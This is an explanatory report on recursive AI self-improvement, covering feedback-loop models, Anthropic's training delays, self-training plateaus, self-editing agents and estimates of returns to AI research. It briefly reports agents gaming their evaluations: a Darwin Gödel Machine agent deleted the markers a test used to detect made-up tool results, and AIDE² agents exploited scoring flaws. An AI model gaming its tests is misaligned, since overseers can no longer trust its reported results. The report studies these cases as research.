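| 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

In the third row, the number is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit. The loop drops back below the threshold well before AGI, but the progress already made isn't lost. In the second row, the number never comes close to 1, yet feedback still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, so the threshold matters less for the dates than its name suggests.

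These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fit surveys of experts and picked the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of path. He acknowledges that feedback and hardening cannot be estimated separately from existing data, so nobody can yet say which row is closest to reality. A new kind of AI could also move the limit outwards and start another period of amplification.

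### Several labs together

AI developers also learn from one another, so an improvement at one lab can raise research productivity at another. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so the gains at either lab alone would fade. Suppose also that each unit of gain at one lab produces 0.4 units at the other. If both labs gain one unit, each then gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. The total of 1.1 puts the pair above the threshold of 1, even though neither lab would reach it alone.

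Each lab has to benefit from the other. If the second lab copies the first but the first learns nothing in return, the number for the pair stays at 0.7. In general, Burtsev puts all the transfers into a matrix and calculates its *spectral radius*, the factor by which gains eventually multiply as they circulate.

In one of Burtsev's simulations, three labs below the threshold that share improvements freely take 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Three secretive labs take 6.1 years, even though they put in 25% more effort, have shorter cycles and include one lab exactly at the threshold. Here too, Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and sharing would add much less if rival labs mostly discover the same things. But the mathematics shows that testing each company separately could miss a loop that runs through the whole industry.

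### What sets the cycle time?

Ord gives rough cycle times for several loops. Designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing better *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of learning from data, takes months. Improving a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can take seconds. *Post-training* adapts an existing model, for example by rewarding correct answers, so a developer can complete a round without repeating pretraining. Ord recommends that governments consider making leading labs report their cycle times for pretraining and post-training.

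None of these loops seems likely to meet both of the theorem's conditions, because the fast ones probably have bounded gains and the slow ones probably have a minimum cycle time. An AI agent could rewrite its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the gains should soon run out if the underlying model never changes. New chips and new models can bring much larger gains, but factories take time to build and models take time to train.

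The need to train each new model might not prevent acceleration. Ord discusses a 2025 argument by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which AI systems keep finding ways to make training faster, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. Suppose each generation halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The developer uses part of this gain to cut training time by a factor of 1.4 and the rest to build a better model. If the first run takes four months, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and infinitely many runs would fit into about 14 months.

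If no run can take less than a month, growth no longer reaches a singularity. But the first five generations still arrive within a year, and after that a new one arrives every month. Efficiency doubles with each generation, so it then grows 4,096-fold per year, compared with eightfold if every run still took four months. The minimum retraining time therefore prevents a singularity but still allows a large acceleration, provided that researchers keep finding improvements this big.

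Starting training runs more often would not shorten the minimum cycle time. A developer that starts a four-month run every month will release a model every month, but each improvement will still take at least four months to increase the developer's research ability.

### Anthropic's two delays

If cycle time limits how fast a loop can accelerate, a developer can slow the loop by lengthening the cycle. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also announces two delays at Anthropic, which Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also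 postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

Under the theorem, a delay in a single cycle postpones a singularity but doesn't prevent it, because adding six weeks to a finite total leaves it finite. A wait in every cycle rules out a singularity because it sets a minimum cycle time. Amodei compares such a wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

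However, 14 days is a very short minimum wait. If nothing but the wait took time, 26 rounds would fit into a year, and a loop that doubled capability each round would grow 67-million-fold. With a wait of 60 days, the low end of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation, six rounds would fit, for 64-fold growth. A wait slows growth less when the rest of the cycle is long. In the fast-research limit of Burtsev's model, adding 14 days to a six-month cycle lengthens the doubling time from 0.85 to 0.92 years, and adding 60 days lengthens it to 1.14 years.

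The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects of waiting with a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimates for these longer waits assume that they begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous, and the uncertainty is large.

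Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The wait therefore slows the loop without stopping it. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

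The six-week postponement has a much smaller estimated effect. According to Lifland, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so the postponed training run can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

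## Do AI systems that retrain or rewrite themselves keep improving?

Several kinds of AI system use their own output to change themselves. Some models train on answers they have generated and checked, others train on their own unchecked text, and some *agents* (models that use tools to carry out tasks) edit the code that runs them. These systems can improve a lot, but in most published experiments the gains shrink within a few rounds. A better check or more data could remove some of these plateaus but not others, depending on the cause.

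Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all this work improves a system against a standard that the system cannot change. They also found that loops improve most when the check is most reliable, with proof checkers first, followed by tests that run code, learned judges, and the model's own confidence. They present this ranking as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

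### Training on answers that pass a check

The standard recipe for self-training comes from STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question in a set.
2. A program compares the answers with an answer key and discards the wrong solutions.
3. For each question it missed, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it.
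4. The developers train the original model on the solutions that survive, and the resulting model starts the next round.

A model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions after training with STaR, compared with 60% when trained on the answers alone.

In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta built a self-rewarding model from Llama 2, which scored its own replies instead of checking them against an answer key. It wrote several replies to each prompt and was trained to prefer the ones it scored highly. With GPT-4 as the judge, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4% over two rounds. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show when the gains would have levelled off.

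### Why the gains flatten

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Another 20% of answers contain errors that it can sometimes spot, and the last 20% contain errors that look right to it. In each round, the model's own check removes half of the errors it can spot, and training makes the model reproduce the mix that remains. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, 70.6%, 72.7% and 73.8% over four rounds and approaches 75% with more. The gains shrink because the errors that the model can spot run out. Errors that look right grow from 20% to nearly 25% of all answers, because the check removes other errors but none of these.

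*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the gain available from such a check the *generation-verification gap*. It is the increase in average accuracy when a model filters or reweights its answers by its own scores. In the example, the gap starts at 6.7 points and falls towards zero.

The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own filtered answers to school maths problems. It fell at a similar rate in small and large models. Some of the early improvement came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better reasoning.

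The models' answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues measured how often at least one of k attempts at a question was correct. Self-training raised this rate when k was small but lowered it when k was large. The models had become more reliable on questions they already often answered correctly, but had lost some correct answers that they used to produce only rarely.

One explanation is *sharpening*, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain about. If those responses are also more likely to be correct, the model improves without any outside information and can answer in one attempt questions that previously took it many.

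This explanation fits the narrowing but can't cover every case. When STaR trained a model to add long numbers, the model usually mastered sums of one length only after mastering shorter ones. Training on problems it could solve let it solve new ones. However, STaR had an answer key, so its check did not weaken as the problems got harder.

Whether a gap exists depends on the task. Song and colleagues found a gap of less than one percentage point on trivia questions, perhaps because a model that can't recall a fact can't recognise it either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap for facts in controlled experiments, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models had a sizeable gap. One of them solved 9% unaided and 26% after filtering. Smaller models apparently could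 not reason well enough to apply even a simple check.

### An equation for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this account into equations. They measure how uncertain a model is about its ordinary answers and about the answers its own check selects. Let G be the difference. In the simplest version, training reduces uncertainty about ordinary answers at a rate αG and about selected answers at a slower rate βG, so

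dG/dt = −(α − β)G.

The gap closes exponentially, and the total improvement in ordinary answers is

G₀ × α/(α − β) = G₀ / (1 − β/α),

where G₀ is the gap at the start. If the selected answers don't improve, the total gain equals the starting gap. If they improve half as fast as ordinary answers, the total is twice the gap, and if they improve 90% as fast, it is ten times the gap. This is the same formula as the limit on total improvement for a contraction, with β/α in place of q. If β equalled α, the gap would never close and improvement would continue for ever. Sun and colleagues assume that β is smaller, so their model can't tell us whether some other loop might keep the two equal.

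Over ten passes through the training questions, the uncertainty of one small model, Phi-4-mini, closely followed exponential curves. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 30% to 45% for competition maths and from 73% to 89% for school maths. But ten data points are too few to distinguish an exponential approach to a limit from slower flattening, and uncertainty is a poor measure of correctness when a model is confident about its mistakes.

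Sun and colleagues also tried to raise the limit by adding answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Across two small models and two sets of problems, the average result ranged from 3.4 points better than self-training alone to 0.8 points worse. The timing of these additions made little difference. Both clear gains came on the competition problems, and the one loss came where the added answers were less accurate than those the model's own check had selected. But a larger advantage in accuracy did not bring a larger gain. The gain was 3.4 points where the added answers were only about one point more accurate, and 1.2 points where they were nearly six points more accurate.

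### When the rules supply the verifier

Self-play in board games avoids the problem of errors that look right, because the rules determine who won. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned Go from the rules alone. From each position it searched ahead through possible moves and chose better ones than its neural network would have alone. It then trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner. A better network improved the next search, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

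The network could also still learn from search at the end of a longer run. After 40 days and 29 million games, the system had a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had 3,055.

Even with a perfect verifier, self-play can leave a system weak in positions that it rarely produces. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in more than 97% of games by steering it into such positions.

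Language models can play a similar game in which one copy sets problems and another solves them. Absolute Zero, from 2025, runs code to check the answers, so it has a reliable verifier. R-Zero, from the same year, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. One model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points in maths over three rounds of R-Zero, but 5.5 of those points came in the first round. As the problems got harder, the share of these most common answers that were right fell from 79% to 63%.

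In another self-play experiment, reported in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the model's own learned judge passed 72% of its answers at the start and 94% at the end, but accuracy on hidden tests stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the errors, so replacing one learned judge with another would not have solved the problem.

### Training on unfiltered output

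Without any check, a loop can lose information that was in the original data. In the simplest example, the model is a bell curve, or Gaussian, defined only by its mean and variance. The loop fits the curve to n real samples, then repeatedly draws n new samples from the fitted curve and refits the curve to those alone.

Each fit tends to underestimate the spread, because samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If we calculate variance as the average squared distance from the sample average, each round multiplies its expected value by (n − 1)/n. After t rounds,

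expected variance = original variance × ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ.

With 100 samples, the expected variance halves after 69 rounds and falls below 1% of the original after 459. With 1,000 samples, the decline takes about ten times as long, but the variance still shrinks toward zero. The mean also drifts, because each sample average is slightly off and the next round samples around that average. The model eventually produces a single value, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean.

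Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual statistical correction, keeps the expected variance constant, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks towards zero. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value, so random errors gradually push the variance down. A few runs with very large variance keep the average constant.

Keeping real data changes the result. The table gives the expected variance, calculated without the n − 1 correction, as a percentage of the original. Every loop starts by fitting 100 real samples.

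| After round | Refit to new samples only | Refit to all samples so far | Refit to 90 new samples and 10 fresh real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% | 95.0% |

When the developer keeps every sample, round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nk²), because the new samples make up an ever smaller share of the total. Each round's proportional loss shrinks as 1/k², and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … has a finite sum, so the variance settles at a positive level. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression. If each round's synthetic data replace the old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but if the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.645 times its first-round level, because its growth follows the same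 series.

Language models also lose variety in this way. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model, each time on text generated by the previous version. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

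Researchers still disagree about how serious this *model collapse* is, partly because they use the term differently. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Performance plateaus in that case, whereas the Gaussian loop without real data collapses to a single value.

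Recent theory, summarized in a survey by Chen and colleagues, suggests that a loop must degrade if the share of outside information shrinks to zero. They add that no practical system has to run that way, and that nobody has established how much outside information is enough. We can calculate this for the Gaussian loop, where one fresh real sample in every 100 holds the variance at 66% of the original. Language is much harder to preserve, because a rare fact missing from a sample can't be recovered from an estimate of the sample's spread.

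Filtering the output doesn't always prevent collapse either. The survey describes a 2026 experiment that trained models on programming tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail test. Their success rate rose and then fell within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Common methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version did not stop the fall.

### Agents that edit their own code

An agent can also improve without changing its underlying model, by editing the scaffold, the code around the model.

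The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program that asks a language model for several improved versions of some code and keeps the best. The program is then run on its own code. With GPT-4, this produced versions that used search strategies such as genetic algorithms. One version developed on a single problem also did better than the original program on five others, including a graph-cutting problem where it scored 74% compared with the original's 59%.

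The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, keeps an archive of complete coding agents. In each round, it picks one, has it study its own failures and edit its own code, and tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive even if they score worse than their parents. Over 80 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the fixed underlying model, the best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

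Two control experiments help explain the gain. When the original agent proposed every edit, the score still reached 39%, so much of the improvement did not require a better editor. The score reached only 23% without the archive, when each edit had to start from the latest agent. One agent also cheated, as EURISKO had, on a test of whether agents made up tool results. It raised its score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up results.

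Self-improving systems often gain less on new tasks than on the tasks that guide their search. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that a 2026 successor, the Mendel Gödel Machine, went from 51% to 93% on its 60 development tasks. With the finished scaffold frozen, it still gained 10 and 13 points on two sets of unseen software problems, less than a third of its 42-point gain on the development tasks.

### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting

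The company Weco AI ran one of the most careful experiments of this kind. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions do better on data that the agent never sees. The language models in both loops stay the same throughout.

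In eight days the system tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' version. On a separate set of tasks, it exploited flaws in its scoring in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent.

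The seven accepted rewrites are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because scores are noisy and a loop that keeps every new record will accept some changes by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that if 99 proposals were exactly as good as the starting version, and their errors were independent, the loop would still accept 4.2 of them on average. Two other complete runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites. The timing of the rewrites is more convincing, because the main run set five new records after step 27, and luck alone would produce only about 1.3. The outside benchmarks are the best evidence, because they were not used to select rewrites.

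Some of the gains also look hard to repeat. The starting agent put its full history into many of its prompts. The final one used a short summary instead, which made typical prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. This leaves more of the budget for trying ideas, but an agent can remove that waste only once. Other changes, such as switching strategy when progress stalls, could help with a wider range of problems, including improving agents.

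### Better performer or better improver?

Good's argument requires each system to be better than the last at building its successor. A rising score doesn't show this, because the system and its improver usually change together. Gains may shrink even as the improver gets better, because the remaining problems are harder, or grow with a fixed improver because the current system is easier to improve.

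A *swap test* distinguishes between these explanations. Researchers give an older and a newer improver the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. Among 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 had run this test.

Three of the four studies found that the newer improver was better, while STOP had mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the three, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2. These results are direct evidence that an AI system can make its improver better, but showing that the advantage keeps growing would require repeated swap tests over several generations.

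AIDE² gave no clear answer. During the eight-day run, the engineers' agent wrote all the rewrites, so the improver never changed. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether the best agent from the first 50 steps could write the rewrites instead. Each improver completed three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. Final grades averaged 0.780 with the new improver and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The new improver got close to its final level in about half as many steps, but three runs are too few to establish a difference. The test also can't show how much the new agent had improved at writing rewrites, because no run used the original starting agent as the improver.

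### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improvement can last only in systems that pass an "introspection threshold". They start from von Neumann's idea of a critical size for machines that build machines. They argue that the equivalent of size for an AI system is its ability to simulate and modify a complete description of itself.

Researchers have used Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that some programs can obtain and use their own source code, to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited time, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. They also prove that, in their formal model, any self-contained program able to direct every possible change to itself must include a description of itself and an interpreter for that description. They find that current language models have only fragments of such self-knowledge.

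The proof doesn't establish a threshold for improvement. A program that can reach every possible version of itself can also reach worse ones, and Zhang and colleagues accept that their condition doesn't guarantee better performance. The condition by itself also isn't hard to meet. A short program can print its own code, and an agent with access to its weights, training code and a computer has a complete description of itself, even if it can't predict what a change will do.

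The condition also applies only to self-contained systems. AlphaGo Zero improved greatly without any model of its own workings, because it could play games to find out whether a change had helped. An AI developer can likewise train a successor and test it. Better self-knowledge might reduce the number of failed attempts, but a simpler explanation for the plateaus in self-training is the limited ability to check whether a change has helped.

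### What sets the plateau?

The most direct way to find the cause of a plateau is to change one part of the loop and see whether progress resumes. In a study described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress, so the verifier was what limited these models.

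A self-improving system can run short of useful new data even while its score on familiar data keeps rising. ECG-RSI, a 2026 system that revises how it prepares training data, cut its error rate on its feedback examples from 40% to 21% in three rounds. Its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when three of the benchmarks got worse. The feedback examples were no longer a good guide to performance elsewhere, and more rounds on them would probably not have helped.

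The underlying model often limits how far agents that edit their own code can improve. STOP's rewritten improver beat the original with GPT-4, but the same procedure failed to beat it with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A scaffold can help a model use its existing abilities, but the model also has to generate the next edit. Switching to a stronger model may therefore restart a stalled loop, and AlphaEvolve's users can replace its language model in this way.

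Letting the system train a model removes that limit but makes the check more important. A-Evolve-Training, a 2026 system, ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over four rounds without human involvement. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87. Partway through, its internal score reached new highs while its leaderboard score did not improve. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It could do this only because the leaderboard provided an outside check. The four rounds took several weeks, whereas AIDE² tested 99 rewrites in eight days.

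## Are returns to AI research high enough to sustain acceleration?

In the power-law model, progress accelerates when the growth exponent p is above 1. Economists usually work out p from how much extra researchers add to progress and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Their measure of capability, A, is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computation to train an equally good model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.

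### Jones's law of research

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. In the form that Tadepalli uses, it is

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where R is research effort and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplication. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because many of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If research effort stays fixed, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

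In most industries β is clearly positive. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady growth in fields from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. A fixed number of human researchers would therefore make slower and slower progress.

AI could change this, because better software can itself increase research effort. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in Jones's law gives

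dA/dt = kA^(1 + λ − β),

so p = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

The ratio r, called the *returns to software research*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. That doubles the number of AI researchers, which is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time.

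For example, suppose λ − β is 0.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 1/(1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 7.7, years, so the model reaches a singularity then if nothing else limits the loop. Efficiency is up 1,024-fold after 5.8 years. If λ − β is −0.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and a 1,024-fold gain takes about 20 years.

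The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, r is 2. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, r is 1.25. But λ − β is 0.2 in both cases, so both lead to a singularity in 7.7 years.

### A jump without acceleration

Progress can become very fast even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) distinguishes an initial jump in the speed of progress from sustained acceleration. Soon after AI systems can do AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers, which would immediately make progress much faster. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on r.

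Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.75, and automation multiplies research effort by 100. Progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16. If efficiency used to double in a year, the next doubling takes about three weeks. Each later doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, but the first ten still take only about 15 months. Many people would call that thousandfold gain an explosion, even though progress slows with each doubling.

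### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R. This ratio equals r when A grows at a constant percentage rate. Under Jones's law, that rate is δR^λA^(−β), so it is constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, which is 1.43 doublings of efficiency a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have doubled about 1.24 times a year since late 2022. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.15. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, and that uncertainty alone means r could be anywhere from 0.68 to 2.15.

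How research effort is measured matters even more. The table keeps the halving time at 8.4 months and changes only the measure of effort, using growth rates that Tadepalli collects.

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 4.8 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.15 |
| Staff and computing power for experiments | 3.2-fold | 0.86 |

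Published estimates vary for similar reasons. They run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Three of the five published ranges extend both below and above 1, and the other two start at 1 or just above it.

The data have other weaknesses. Company headcounts include people who do no research, and AI companies have published little about how much computation they have used to train models since 2024. The two growth rates often come from different periods. Most studies measure the computation needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to use one.

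Dividing the growth rates to get r also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. The method underestimates r if efficiency growth was speeding up during the period, because some of the effect of extra research has yet to appear in the growth rate, and overestimates r if growth was slowing down.

Some past gains might not continue without more chips. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining gain of about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year, does not depend on scale. Dividing that rate by the growth in company staff gives an r of only 0.1. This estimate may be too low, since researchers with ever more chips had little reason to look for methods that suit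 small training runs.

### How strong is the loop now?

The condition that r must be above 1 applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider how strong the loop is while people still do much of it. They break the loop into links and give each link an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. This loop produces self-sustaining acceleration if

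r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1.

If AI did all the research and its workforce grew in proportion to efficiency, the last two terms would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many test scores. Doubling the computation used in training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Growth then keeps its pace only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

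They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6.

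This calculation probably overstates the average return. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. Also, the engineers' answers come from Anthropic's report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

However, the recent return may be higher than the average. If the first 8 of the 16 points had added nothing and the last 8 had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft.

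The threshold is uncertain too. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small-scale pretraining to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples every year, the first estimate makes r about 0.37 and the second makes it about 2.1. To meet the threshold, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by 42% under the first estimate or 7% under the second. An increase of 9% per point would therefore be far too low under the first but high enough under the second.

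### A second way to measure the loop

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the return to a one-point model improvement without relying on engineers' opinions. Older data on the trade-off between better models and more copies imply that a one-point improvement is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. If a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more AI researchers should raise research effort by 1% times their share of research spending. A one-point improvement should therefore raise research effort by 15% to 30% times that share.

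AI companies don't publish the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI researchers. If it were 10%, each point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, far less than the engineers' answers suggest. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget this way, even if we use the more favourable figure for the value of a point.

That share may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though it could still be small if it started very small. The method also assumes that companies know how useful AI researchers are, which is hard to judge when the tools change every few months.

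### Why a strong loop may weaken

Even if the product of elasticities rose above 1, it might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. By Amdahl's law, the other part would increasingly limit the whole, so growth would speed up and then fade unless AI learned to improve that part too. Algorithms can also approach a limit. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible speed can become at most twice as fast.

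In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about how soon progress would level off with better models.

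The loop could also accelerate without improving AI at most other work. AI systems need only get better at finding efficient algorithms to sustain it, and a computer can check many of those results automatically. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics could progress rapidly while AI improved much more slowly at work that is hard to score.

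### Two conditions instead of one

Jones's law combines all researchers into a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by doing more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already performs, or by learning to perform a larger share of the tasks. A software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of improvement to happen fast enough.

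Efficiency gains alone don't sustain acceleration because people become the bottleneck. Suppose people must do the tasks that make up a tenth of the work. If extra work on some tasks can't make up for less work on others, research can never exceed ten times what people could do alone, however much work AI does. Tadepalli assumes that extra work can partly make up for less, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Halving the human share would raise the limit almost sixfold again.

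Automating more tasks is not enough to sustain acceleration either if efficiency stays the same. The same chips then have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. The total amount of AI labour doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

Each condition requires a return above 1. The efficiency return is r, but calculated from the cost of running AI rather than training it. The automation return is the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the automation return at 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

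The efficiency estimate averages four studies. Three estimate efficiency growth at 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and the fourth is Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 9% a year for gains that don't depend on scale. Without the fourth, the return would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07. So whether the loop is right at the threshold or comfortably above it depends partly on whether past gains would have been possible with a fixed number of chips.

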